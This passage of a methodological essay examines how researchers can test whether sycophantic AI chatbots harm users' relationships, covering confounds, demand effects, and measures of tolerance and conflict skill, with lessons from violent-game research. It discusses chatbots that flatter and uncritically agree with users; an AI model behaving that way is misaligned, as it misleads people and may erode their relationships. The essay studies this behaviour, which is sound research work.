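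Readers easily lose track of the comparison. *New study*, in the newsletter technosapiens, describes the four groups and then reports that "those in the AI condition" felt less satisfied with their human interactions. The trial has not shown that people who used AI ended up less satisfied than people who didn't, but a reader would naturally conclude this from that wording.

None of this matters much to a developer choosing between these two versions, since users of one ended up less satisfied than users of the other. But supporting the claim that agreeable AI damages human relationships requires one of the comparisons in the first three rows.

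### Games that differed in more than violence

Researchers on violent video games had a similar problem. Many compared a shooting or fighting game with a racing, puzzle or sports game. Besides violence, these games differ in difficulty, pace and competition, any of which might make players more aggressive. To show that only the violence differed, researchers often had a few people rate both games beforehand. If the ratings of difficulty or pace did not differ significantly, they treated the games as matched.

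In *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?*, Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues explain that a non-significant difference in a pretest doesn't show that two games are alike, because the pretest may have been too small to tell. With 15 people rating each game, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.75 to be significant. In one pretest, Arriaga and colleagues had 20 people rate a shooter and a motocross game on 14 qualities. Because they were making so many comparisons, they set a very strict threshold for significance and dismissed differences as large as *d* = 1.25. Under this method, games are more likely to pass as alike when fewer people rate them.

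Hilgard and colleagues recommend the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

*B* = Pr(data | no difference) / Pr(data | a difference of a stated size).

Suppose the stated size is a *d* of 0.43, the original estimate for the effect of violent games on aggressive behaviour, and the ratings differ by 0.10. With 40 people in two equal groups, *B* is 1.6, which barely favours a match. With 200 people, it is 12. A small pretest gives a Bayes factor close to 1, so it provides little evidence either way.

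Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the pretest by Arriaga and colleagues and found evidence of about three to one that the games matched on excitement, but nearly four to one that they differed in difficulty. They also calculated that a pretest in which each person rates one game needs at least 66 people to give three-to-one evidence of a match, even if the average ratings are exactly equal. Sceptics of the violence hypothesis had made the same mistake in their own pretests.

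Measuring the other qualities and adjusting for them does not reliably solve the problem. Researchers who measure difficulty imprecisely will adjust too little for it. And if violence itself makes a game feel more exciting, adjusting for excitement removes part of the effect they are looking for.

In their 2019 experiment, Hilgard and colleagues instead made four versions of a single game, *Doom II*. In the violent versions, players killed aliens, which exploded in gore. In the less violent ones, they used a gadget like a remote control to send lost, silly-looking aliens home. In the hard versions the aliens fought back, and in the easy ones they just walked slowly towards the player. The violent and less violent versions had the same controls, and their aliens behaved the same way. Players rated the violent versions far more violent (*d* = 2.1) but no more difficult.

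After playing for 15 minutes, each participant read an insulting review, supposedly by another participant, of an essay he had written. He then chose how long that person would have to keep a hand in painfully cold water. The researchers recruited 446 male students and analysed 275, after excluding many who had guessed the hypothesis. The effect of violence was *d* = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.35), and the effect of difficulty was *d* = 0.10 (−0.13 to 0.34).

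The result is strong evidence against the original estimate of around 0.43, because the data were about 14 times as probable if violence had no effect as if it had an effect of that size. It is weak evidence against an effect of around 0.30, the figure that defenders of the effect proposed after correcting for publication bias, because the data were only twice as probable if there was no effect. The less violent game may also have been violent enough to provoke some aggression, and 29% of participants chose the longest possible time in the water, which could have hidden a difference. The experiment is consistent with the suspicion that badly matched games inflated earlier results, but selective publication could have inflated them too, and one experiment can't show how much each contributed.

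### What else changes when a chatbot agrees

Researchers can alter a chatbot more easily than a game, because they can keep the same model and change its instructions. But an AI told to agree may also write more warmly or at greater length, seem more useful, or get more facts wrong.

Although Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions on tone, people in their study 2 rated the sycophantic AI higher for understanding and care (*d* = 0.54). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were about equal (*d* = 0.07) but, as with the games, this doesn't prove that the versions matched on these measures, because with 391 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.27. In the three-week trial, people did find their conversations with the sycophantic AI more helpful.

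How much such a difference matters depends on how strongly the extra quality affects the outcome. As a rough guide, if everything is in standard deviations,

contribution of warmth = difference in warmth × effect of warmth on the outcome.

If the two versions differed in warmth by 0.54 standard deviations, each standard deviation of warmth would have to lower satisfaction by about 0.37 to explain the whole 0.20 drop in satisfaction. That seems like a large effect, and Kirk and colleagues found no detectable harm to social health from a warmer AI, so warmth alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

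It is also unclear whether all of the warmth should count as a confound. If a user feels cared for because the AI agreed with her, that feeling is part of the effect of agreement. But she may instead feel cared for because the AI used kinder words, which it could also have used while disagreeing.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that can help researchers check what they have changed in a chatbot's behaviour. Its eight items cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. People read conversations between a user and a chatbot that researchers had instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In a sample of 291 people, the flattering chatbots scored an average of 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging ones 2.70 (*d* = 2.32). In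 a second sample of 295 people, *d* was 1.57.

Such a check can show that people notice the intended difference, but not that nothing else changed. In the first sample, the chatbots differed in agreement (*d* = 2.17), but also in obsequiousness (1.85) and excitement (0.46). A large difference on the check also doesn't imply a large effect on relationships. The two versions of *Doom II*, for example, differed by 2.1 in perceived violence but by 0.11 in the aggression that followed.

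The scores also show how hard it is to make a chatbot neutral on every topic. The challenging chatbots averaged 2.39 for uncritical agreement in conversations about moral questions but 3.04, almost exactly the midpoint, in those about personal matters. The same instruction can apparently produce clear disagreement on one topic and near neutrality on another. Researchers should therefore check that a neutral AI is neutral on the topics their participants will discuss.

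It also matters who does the rating. Rehani and colleagues used outside readers, and users may be slower to notice that an AI is flattering them. Language models are cheaper raters, and their ratings also distinguished the two kinds of chatbot, but the gap in excitement was about two points in their ratings and 0.4 in people's. A researcher who relied on language models to match two chatbots could correct a difference that people barely notice.

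### Varying warmth and agreement separately

People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic tended to rate it as more empathetic. Rehani and colleagues cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. So an experiment that sets out only to increase one quality will probably increase the other too. Rehani and colleagues suggest building chatbots that are high in one facet of sycophancy and low in the rest.

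Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone independently in their study 2a. Tone did not detectably change how people judged the dispute, but a friendly tone narrowed the gap in moral trust between agreeable and disapproving replies by 0.57 points. That result only just reached statistical significance. A trial on relationships could use the same design over several weeks, with an even-handed AI in place of the disapproving one.

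Suppose a woman has refused to look after her mother at Christmas and her brother is angry. The four versions might reply like this:

| | Agrees with her | Takes no side |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That sounds exhausting. He may have felt left to cope alone, but you needed a break and you were right to say no." | "That sounds exhausting. You needed a break, and he may have felt left to cope alone." |
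| Cool | "He may have felt left to cope alone, but you needed a break. Saying no was right." | "You needed a break. He may have felt left to cope alone." |

All four replies mention her need for a break and her brother's feelings, so leaving out his side can't explain a difference between the columns. To keep usefulness and accuracy similar in real conversations, a model could first list the relevant facts and points of view, then write them up in the assigned style at a fixed length. The warm reply that takes no side matters most to developers, because it would show whether an assistant can stay sympathetic without approving of everything.

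Kirk and colleagues adjusted warmth by changing the model's internal workings rather than its instructions, which comes even closer to altering a single game. A researcher who varied warmth this way would still have to check that agreement stayed the same.

The effect of agreement is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows. Detecting an average effect of 0.20 with 80% power takes about 200 people per version, or 800 in total, the same as a trial with only two versions. Testing whether agreement has a larger effect when the AI is warm takes about 800 people per version, or 3,200 in total, if the effect differs by 0.20 between the rows. To find out whether any of the four versions raises or lowers satisfaction, the trial would also need the group that writes about the same problems without an AI.

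## Could participants be giving the answers a study seems to want?

Nearly all the outcomes in these trials are answers to questionnaires. Even with better comparison groups, participants who work out what the researchers expect could adjust their answers to match. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose "demand characteristics".

Martin Orne developed the idea of demand characteristics while studying hypnosis. As Corneille and Lush recount in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, he noticed that people were often willing to do boring and unpleasant tasks when an experimenter asked them to. He concluded that most of them wanted to be "good subjects" and help science. In 1962 he defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues could include campus rumours, the way researchers recruited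 people, the laboratory and the procedure.

### How a cue changes an answer

*Research Artifacts and the Social Psychology of Psychological Experiments* describes three steps: a participant has to pick up a cue, be willing to go along with it and be able to respond as it suggests. The first step is really two, because someone can notice that a chatbot keeps praising her without wondering what the researchers hope to learn from it. If only half the participants who reached each of the four steps completed it, one in sixteen would change her answer.

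Corneille and Lush add that participants may guess the hypothesis wrong or may not want to help. Someone who wants to help but has misread the hypothesis can accidentally work against it. Someone who resents being studied may try to spoil the result, but will end up supporting the hypothesis if she has it backwards.

People can also change their answers in different ways. Suppose a woman in a trial suspects that the researchers expect AI to spoil friendships. She may report less satisfaction with her friends than she feels. She may dwell on their failings until she does feel dissatisfied. Or she may come to feel dissatisfied without realising that her own expectation produced the feeling. Corneille and Lush call this last response phenomenological control. They describe an experiment in which people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It didn't, but in later interviews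 about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

If this happened in an AI trial, the drop in satisfaction would be real, but it would come from what people had heard about chatbots, so making the assistant less agreeable wouldn't help them.

### Does telling people the hypothesis change their answers?

Researchers can study the later steps of the chain by telling participants the hypothesis, which supplies the earlier ones. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies of this kind. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by *g* = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

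That is as large as the effects that three weeks with a sycophantic AI had on social satisfaction and on the preference for AI advice, so it seems demand alone could have produced both.

But effects vary widely around that average. The meta-analysis's prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, is −0.46 to 0.89. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about a quarter of them are below zero, meaning that learning the hypothesis moved people away from it.

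Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found no effect in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, the website that both of the main AI teams used, and told a randomly chosen group the study's hypothesis. The experiments used a dictator game (in which a participant decides how much money to share with someone else), a moral dilemma, and an attempt to change attitudes towards a social group. Learning the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about it, but not their choices, judgments or attitudes.

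This null result is fairly informative. If the three experiments were equal in size and split evenly, each had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, and together they could have detected an average effect of about 0.12.

The two findings are compatible, since zero lies well inside the prediction interval. It is harder to say which kinds of study produce large effects. One clue comes from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019), which reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks from economics. Participants were given hints of two strengths. The weak hint was that the researchers expected people to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. The strong hint used the words "You will do us a favor" to ask for the same change.

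Responses to weak hints in opposite directions differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and responses to strong hints in opposite directions differed by 0.6. Yet weak and strong hints were about equally effective at changing what people thought the hypothesis was. This suggests that knowing the hypothesis matters less than feeling that the researcher has asked for something, although the question about the hypothesis offered only two answers and could have missed differences in how sure people were. Nobody in the AI trials asked participants for a favour, so the weak hints are the better guide to those trials.

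Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) deliberately tried to distort their own results by giving the two groups in a comparison strong hints in opposite directions. Their participants came from a laboratory and two recruitment websites, Prolific and MTurk. The hints never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but where the true difference was zero, they produced false positives in the larger online samples. A large sample can make even a slight distortion statistically significant, so effects of 0.20 or less call for caution in trials with hundreds of people per group.

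De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, review the evidence and conclude that these effects are probably limited and that good design usually deals with them. Their review mainly covers experimental economics, where participants often play for real money. But money may matter less than expected, because in the earlier experiments with hints, people responded to the hints about as much when their choices were hypothetical as when real money was at stake.

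### Demand matters only when it differs between groups

Even if every participant shades her answers, a comparison between two groups can still be right. De Quidt and colleagues split the observed difference into three parts:

observed difference = true effect + demand in the treatment group − demand in the comparison group.

If demand lowers everyone's reported satisfaction by the same amount, the last two terms cancel. They don't cancel if the treatment reveals the hypothesis, and random assignment doesn't prevent this. In an example from the paper, a man would normally share $4 of his $10 whether or not the recipient knew about the choice. When the recipient knows, he infers that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, he infers that the researcher wants selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher then reports a $5 effect, although the true effect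 is zero.

For the AI trial, suppose that a share *p* of the sycophantic group and a share *q* of the neutral group suspect that the researchers expect people to become dissatisfied with their friends. If each suspicious person lowers her answer by *s* standard deviations, then

bias = *s* × (*p* − *q*).

If *s* is 0.21, the meta-analysis's average, demand could explain the whole drop of 0.20 only if *p* exceeded *q* by 95 percentage points. Nearly everyone with the sycophantic AI would have to guess the hypothesis, and almost nobody with the neutral one. If 30% guessed it in the first group and 10% in the second, the bias would be 0.04. If people responded unusually strongly to their guesses, with *s* at 0.89, the top of the prediction interval, a gap of 22 points would be enough.

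### Would a flattered user guess?

By the time of these experiments, many people had heard of AI sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues ran all their studies between January and April 2026. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues were already citing prominent media reports of chatbots encouraging delusions.

Some users had gone further and worked out the hypothesis for themselves. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users there recognised flattery from stock openings such as praise for their question. They also tested the model by proposing bad business ideas, posing as somebody else or putting the same question to a rival model. One user made a claim close to the one the trial set out to test, that people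 feel justified in distancing themselves from friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them that they are right and their friends are the problem.

The design of the trial could also have helped participants guess what the study was testing. Over three weeks, the researchers repeatedly asked them how well the AI understood them and about their social lives. Orne remarked that when researchers give a test twice with some treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" realises that the researchers expect a change. People on paid panels have often taken part in many studies, and these participants also earned a $10 bonus for finishing, which may have made some of them keener to please.

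But most of these cues were the same in every AI group. Everyone answered the same questions for the same bonus, and nobody knew which version of the AI they had or saw the other versions. The questions about how much the AI had validated and challenged participants made the study's purpose clear, but they came only at the end.

A participant who noticed the flattery would also have to guess what the study was testing. Press reports had mostly linked sycophancy to delusions and suicidal thoughts, so she might expect questions about her mental health. Noshin and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about sycophancy, so those users are a poor guide to how many people would recognise it. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic AI's replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of the disapproving AI's. This is consistent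 with most participants taking the agreement at face value, although people can recognise flattery and still enjoy it.

The results also count against the idea that participants were generally trying to please the researchers. Participants trying to confirm that AI spoils friendships would presumably have said that they felt less understood by people and saw less of them. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable difference in either.

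Demand effects could even have hidden part of the drop in satisfaction. Few people like to admit that a chatbot has made them less satisfied with their friends, and someone who has grown fond of her AI may want to defend it. If so, the true drop is larger than 0.20.

Demand effects probably explain little of the drop in satisfaction, but they could more easily explain the stronger preference for AI advice. After a dozen pleasant conversations with a chatbot that the researchers provided, participants may have said they would go back to it for advice partly out of politeness. The neutral group may have felt less of this pressure, because they found their chatbot less helpful and less understanding.

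The experiments on single disputes are even more vulnerable to this problem, because their two AIs gave participants opposite messages. A participant who reads that she was in the wrong may be persuaded, or may assume that the researchers consider this the right answer. Weak hints in opposite directions distort answers by 0.13 on average. A distortion of that size would account for about a fifth of the live experiment's effect on feeling in the right and half of its effect on willingness to repair the relationship.

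### Guessing in research on aggression and social media

Research on aggression has faced this problem for over fifty years. In the 1960s psychologists reported a "weapons effect", in which seeing a weapon made people act more aggressively. Corneille and Lush write that Page and Scheidt generally failed to reproduce it in 1971, but did find it among participants who knew the hypothesis and seemed willing to go along with it.

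Participants can also easily guess the purpose of an experiment on violent games, especially when they play a gory game and then get the chance to hurt someone. Many participants in the *Doom II* experiment guessed it, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

Excluding participants who guessed the study's purpose removes the most obvious source of demand effects but can introduce another bias. If the violent version of the game makes the purpose easier to guess, that group loses more of its perceptive or suspicious players than the other group does. The remaining groups then differ in more than the game they played, despite random assignment.

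Trials that ask people to quit social media can't hide the treatment. After years of headlines about social media's harms, people who give up Instagram for a month probably expect to feel better. People who carry on as usual know they haven't quit, and have no reason to report an improvement. The pressure to give the expected answer therefore differs between the groups almost by design.

Comparing two chatbots avoids most of this problem, because everyone gets a chatbot. Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who have no AI brings it back, but less so if the group without AI has a task that might plausibly change them, such as writing about their problems.

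### What the remedies cost

Researchers can give participants a cover story, for example that they are testing how easy an assistant is to use. This costs almost nothing, but it deceives people, which researchers in some neighbouring fields consider unacceptable. It may also fail without anyone noticing, because a participant who suspects the story may be too polite to say so, and one who believes it may try to support the false hypothesis it implies. A cover story is therefore safest when it doesn't imply any particular result.

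A more elaborate version measures the outcome in what looks like a separate study. A week after the last conversation, participants could be invited to take a survey about friendship under another project's name. Few would connect the two. But the researchers would have to link participants' answers across the two studies without telling them at the time, explain the deception afterwards and accept that some people won't take the survey. If more people drop out of one group than the other, the comparison becomes less reliable.

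Asking people at the end what they thought the study was about is easier, but the answers are unreliable. In Nichols and Maner's *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants learned the hypothesis at the start, but Corneille and Lush report that none admitted knowing it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. More searching questions can lead people to claim awareness they didn't have. In 1969 Page found, using a 17-item questionnaire, that only people who had guessed the purpose of a conditioning experiment showed its effect. His critic Staats replied that the questionnaire practically prompted people to say they had seen through the experiment.

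Participants' guesses about a study's purpose are still worth collecting, mainly to see whether they differ between groups. The main article by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't report asking for them. *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein and colleagues, 2012) found that the method sections of experiments in two leading psychology journals also very often left out whether researchers had probed for suspicion.

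An expectancy study asks people who never took part in the trial to predict its results. Researchers could show one group transcripts from the sycophantic AI and another group transcripts from the neutral one, and ask both to predict how satisfied the user would say she was with her friends. If the predictions match, demand is unlikely to explain a difference in the trial. If they differ, the result is ambiguous, because people may correctly predict a real effect. Such a study needs a few hundred people for a few minutes each, so it is the most useful of these remedies for the effort it takes.

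De Quidt and colleagues propose adding demand deliberately. Researchers tell some people in each group that they expect higher answers, and tell others that they expect lower ones. If these hints are stronger than anything participants inferred on their own, and most people comply with them, the answer without any demand must lie between the two results.

The table shows how this could work for satisfaction with social interactions on a seven-point scale. The middle column gives the averages from the three-week trial, and the other numbers are invented.

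| | Told to expect lower satisfaction | No hint | Told to expect higher satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic AI | 5.47 | 5.51 | 5.56 |
| Neutral AI | 5.66 | 5.70 | 5.74 |

To bound the effect, one pairs the hints in the two most extreme ways:

largest drop: 5.47 − 5.74 = −0.27

smallest drop: 5.56 − 5.66 = −0.10

Without hints, satisfaction was 0.19 points lower with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Even if demand had pushed the two groups in opposite directions as hard as the hints did, the sycophantic AI would still have lowered satisfaction by 0.10 points. If this calculation had instead shown higher satisfaction with the sycophantic AI, demand could have explained the entire result.

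In one experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had people press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without a small payment for each 100 points. When participants got weak hints about what the researchers wanted, the bounds on the effect of payment were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With strong hints, they were 0.23 and 1.21. Both ranges are above zero, so demand could not explain why paid people worked harder.

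Small effects are less secure. If weak hints shifted satisfaction in each AI group by 0.13 standard deviations, their average effect on choices in the economic tasks, the bounds on the drop of 0.20 would be 0.07 and 0.33. With strong hints and a shift of 0.6, the bounds would run from a rise of 0.40 to a drop of 0.80, too wide a range to show whether satisfaction rose or fell. Researchers therefore need a hint only just stronger than the cues already in the study, but they can't measure how strong those cues are.

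Precise estimates also require a large sample. With a standard deviation of 0.95, showing that the smallest drop in the invented example differs from zero would take about 1,440 people in each of the four cells with hints, or nearly 5,800 in all. Asking everyone the question normally and then repeating it at the end with a hint would take fewer people. When de Quidt and colleagues tried this with strong hints, they got much the same bounds as from separate groups. About 65% of people changed their answers in the direction of the hint, 30% didn't change them and 5% went the other way.

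Researchers need none of these methods if the outcome doesn't depend on what participants say about themselves. A friend who doesn't know which AI a participant used can report whether the participant has become less patient. But researchers then have to recruit a second person for every participant, and the participant may tell the friend about the chatbot. Researchers can also record behaviour that participants don't think of as part of the study, such as how quickly they answer messages from friends, but this intrudes on their privacy and their friends'.

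Demand can also affect behaviour. Corneille and Lush describe an experiment by Doyen and colleagues on whether cues about old age change how fast people walk. Participants walked more slowly when the experimenter expected the cues to slow them down, and faster when the experimenter expected the reverse. In a trial of AI, anyone who meets the participants or scores their behaviour should therefore not know which AI each participant used.

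## How can expectations, tolerance and conflict skill be measured?

Hiding from scorers which AI a participant used protects a result only if the researchers chose a scoring method beforehand. Aggression researchers often didn't choose one in advance. Their most common laboratory measure is the noise-blast task, formally the competitive reaction time task. A participant plays a reaction game, usually of 25 or 30 rounds, against a fictitious opponent. Before each round she chooses how loud a noise the opponent will hear if he loses, and often how long it will last. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

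A game of 25 rounds can produce 50 numbers per person, and researchers have turned them into scores in many ways. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) describes teams that used only the first round, averaged the rounds after a loss, multiplied volume by the square root of duration, or counted how often someone chose one of the three loudest settings. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) reports that Elson later found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications. Most of the methods appeared only once.

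To see how much the choice matters, Elson and colleagues applied 13 published methods to their own experiments. In one, 84 people played a shooting game. Half fired grenades and saw gory deaths, and the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. The table shows some of the results from this one set of data.

| Score | *p* | Apparent effect of the violent game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loud settings (8 to 10) | < .001 | More aggression |
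| Number of quiet settings (1 to 3) | .002 | Less aggression |
| Average volume | .074 | No significant effect |
| Average duration | .334 | No significant effect |
| Volume in the first round | .779 | No significant effect |

Players of the violent game chose both extremes more often, and these largely cancelled out in the average. Only two of the 13 published scores differed significantly between the groups. In a second experiment, which compared winning with losing at a football game, one of six scores differed significantly. In the third and largest experiment, with 214 people, none of the 13 did.

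If a game had no effect and the 13 scores were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The actual scores overlap, so the chance is lower, but a researcher who can choose a score after seeing the results will still get false positives more than 5% of the time. Meta-analyses of such results have the same problem, so Elson (2019) argues in *Examining Psychological Science Through Systematic Meta-Method Analysis* that anyone who averages a field's results should also check how standardised its methods were.

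Defenders of the task think the danger is smaller. Warburton and Bushman (2019), in *The competitive reaction time task*, argue that the task's flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of questions, and that there is little evidence of misuse. Hyatt and colleagues, in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, found that the link between scores and personality traits varied only slightly with the scoring method.

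That is reassuring for studies that compare personalities, but less so for experiments. In Elson and colleagues' data, people who chose louder blasts on average also tended to choose longer ones (*r* = .82 and .76 in the two experiments that measured both). Scores that rank people so similarly will have similar correlations with personality. But experiments test for a small difference between groups, which can easily show up in one score and not in another.

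Both sides recommend preregistration, but it doesn't establish which score is best. Lobbestael and colleagues based their scoring on how the data clustered. In a sample of 423 people, settings from before the opponent's first blast formed one cluster and settings from after it formed another, so they recommend averaging the two sets separately.

### Does a noise blast predict aggression?

Even a standard score may lack predictive validity, meaning that it may not predict how people behave outside the laboratory. McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, explain that predictive validity is hard to achieve because ethics committees allow only very mild harm, so laboratory studies cover only the least serious things people do to each other. In the hot-sauce version, a participant pours sauce for a stranger who supposedly dislikes spicy food and will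 have to finish it, which is unkind but much less serious than punching someone.

The tasks also prevent most of what people do in a conflict. In the noise-blast task, a participant can't talk, warn her opponent or offer a truce. The researcher records aggression even if she sends one very loud blast to make him stop, and the computer's settings don't change in response if she turns the volume down to calm things. Participants still seem to treat the game as an exchange. Across the three experiments by Elson and colleagues, the previous round's outcome and the opponent's settings in it explained between 13% and 41% of the variation in what a typical participant chose next.

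Researchers who defend such tasks argue that the relation between concepts should carry over to the real world, even though noise blasts don't look like fights. Anderson and Bushman (1997) make this case in *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*. For example, insults can make both five-year-olds and adults more aggressive, even though an insult that enrages a five-year-old won't enrage an adult. They compared laboratory and real-world studies of eight influences on aggression, including provocation, alcohol, heat and sex, and concluded that the results were generally consistent.

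This is a good reason not to dismiss the tasks just because they are artificial. It helps less with violent media, one of the eight influences, because critics also dispute the real-world evidence there. Similar averages also don't show that the people who send the loudest blasts are the ones who start fights. In *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm*, Chester and Lasko tested a standard version of the task in two preregistered studies with 344 people in all. Scores rose after provocation and agreed with other laboratory measures, but the evidence for validity outside the laboratory was mixed.

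Some researchers have made the task more realistic by replacing the imaginary opponent with a real one. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, romantic partners sat in the same room and sent each other real blasts of noise, choosing only the volume. However, the blasts still had to substitute for anything the couples might have said.

In their research on games, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein instead asked carers to rate teenagers' aggressive behaviour. Carers see slammed doors and fights with siblings over many months, which is much closer to what the public worries about. But they don't see what happens at school, and those who disapprove of games may judge keen players more harshly. Researchers studying AI face the same choice between a controlled laboratory task and the judgment of someone who knows the participant.

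### Social expectations

The experiments on sycophantic AI have mostly measured expectations with direct questions. Only one of Ibrahim and colleagues' questions, about the effort needed to be understood, requires a prediction. For the questions about feeling understood and being satisfied in the three-week trial, people judged what had already happened, so their answers depended on how their friends had behaved as well as on what they had expected.

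The social health scale that Guingrich and Graziano used also relies on such judgments, with statements such as "I feel I belong in my community". They also asked participants directly whether the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. Participants can hardly know this, because they would have to know how the same three weeks would have gone without the task. One of the scores measured only how far an answer was from the neutral midpoint, so on a seven-point scale, moderate harm (2) and moderate help (6) would both score 2. That score shows how strong people think an effect was, but not whether they think it was good or bad.

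Research on couples and friends offers a better-tested alternative. Harry Reis and colleagues developed a scale for perceived partner responsiveness, the sense that another person understands, values and supports you. People rate how well each of several statements fits their partner. Several statements give a steadier measure than one, and researchers could compare the results with earlier work on human relationships. But the scale measures experience, so a study of expectations would have to reword its statements as predictions, such as "If I told her about this, she would understand."

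Researchers could also ask people to predict how a real conversation will go, have them hold it within a few days, and then ask how it went. Suppose people who used a sycophantic AI predict an effort of 4.5 out of 7 and report 3.5 afterwards, while people who used a neutral AI predict 4.1 and also report 3.5. The sycophantic AI would have made people more pessimistic about their friends without making the conversations harder. That would matter mainly if the pessimism stopped people from having the conversation. Researchers would therefore have to record who never had it, because those who did may be the least pessimistic.

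### Tolerance of disagreement

The three-week trial's closest measure of tolerance of disagreement was intellectual humility, roughly the recognition that one's own views may be wrong. But people can admit that they might be wrong about politics and still leave the room when a relative disagrees with them.

The scale of receptiveness to opposing views, which Julia Minson, Frances Chen and Catherine Tinsley published in 2020, comes closer. Its 18 items cover curiosity about opposing views, annoyance at hearing them, contempt for the people who hold them, and the belief that some topics should be off limits. It was designed for social and political issues, so researchers would have to check that it also works for personal disagreements, such as when a friend thinks you treated your brother badly. Most people also like to think of themselves as open-minded, so their answers may hide a decline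 in receptiveness.

Choices are harder to fake when people must give something up to make them. In a 2017 study, Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl offered people on both sides of the debate over same-sex marriage a chance at a slightly larger prize if they read the other side's arguments. About two thirds turned it down. A trial of AI assistants could offer a similar choice in a live conversation. After three weeks, participants would each talk online to a stranger who disagrees with them, knowing they can leave after five minutes without losing pay. Researchers would record how long each participant stayed, how they rated the stranger and whether they would talk to that person again.

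Time alone is a poor measure, since people may leave because they are bored or stay because they want to win. A comparison with strangers who agree takes care of the boredom. Suppose the average conversation lasts this many minutes:

| | Stranger agrees | Stranger disagrees | Time lost to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Sycophantic AI | 11 | 7 | 4 |

With a disagreeing stranger, the sycophantic group leaves two minutes earlier than the neutral group. One of those minutes reflects less patience with strangers in general, and the other reflects less tolerance of disagreement. Detecting the effect on tolerance takes a much larger sample because it is a difference between two differences. If each of the four averages comes from the same number of people, the estimate has twice the variance of a simple comparison between two of them.

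The ratings help to identify people who stayed in the conversation to win, such as someone who argues for fifteen minutes and then calls the stranger an idiot.

### Conflict skill

To measure conflict skill, researchers have to watch people in a conflict. Psychologists who study couples have long done this by asking partners to pick a real disagreement and discuss it on camera, often for ten or fifteen minutes. Trained coders then watch the recording and note, for example, when someone criticises, listens, admits a fault or proposes a solution. Researchers can use the same method with friends or flatmates.

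The coders have to agree with each other, and simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders each find an apology in 10% of the discussions and give the same answer 90% of the time. Two coders who marked 10% of the discussions at random would agree 82% of the time, since most discussions contain no apology. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

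When one of these coders sees an apology, the other sees it only half the time, so their scores would be too unreliable to detect a small effect of AI.

Coding also takes a lot of time. Two coders would need at least 200 hours between them to each watch 400 discussions of 15 minutes once. Language models could score transcripts much faster, but people would have to check a sample, and transcripts leave out sighs and eye-rolling. Because there are so many behaviours to count, coded discussions also give researchers as much freedom to choose which score to report as the noise-blast task does, so researchers should choose one main score before they see the data.

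A more basic problem is that behaviour in a real quarrel depends on motive as well as skill. A woman who believes she did nothing wrong won't apologise, however good she is at apologising. To measure the skill itself, researchers could give everyone the same new dispute, tell them which mistake their character made, and ask them to repair the relationship as well as they can. A trained actor could play the other person, so that nobody gets an unusually easy or difficult opponent. People may behave better in such an exercise than they do at home, so researchers would still need the discussion with a real partner to see what they actually do.

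Negotiations for real money test whether people can find terms. Suppose two friends are planning a holiday and have to settle the dates and who pays for the car. The researcher privately gives each a list of points, which convert into cash:

| | Winning on dates | Winning on the car | Points if they split both | Points if each wins what matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
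| Friend B | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

If they meet in the middle on both questions, they earn 80 points between them, but they can earn 120 if they find out that A cares more about the dates and B about the car. The joint total is higher when people learn what the other side wants, which a sycophantic AI might discourage them from doing. Each person's own total depends more on how hard they bargained. The task is easy to score and leaves little room for argument about the result, but it doesn't involve guilt, hurt feelings or a shared past, so someone can be excellent at it and still be unable to apologize.

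### Asking the other person

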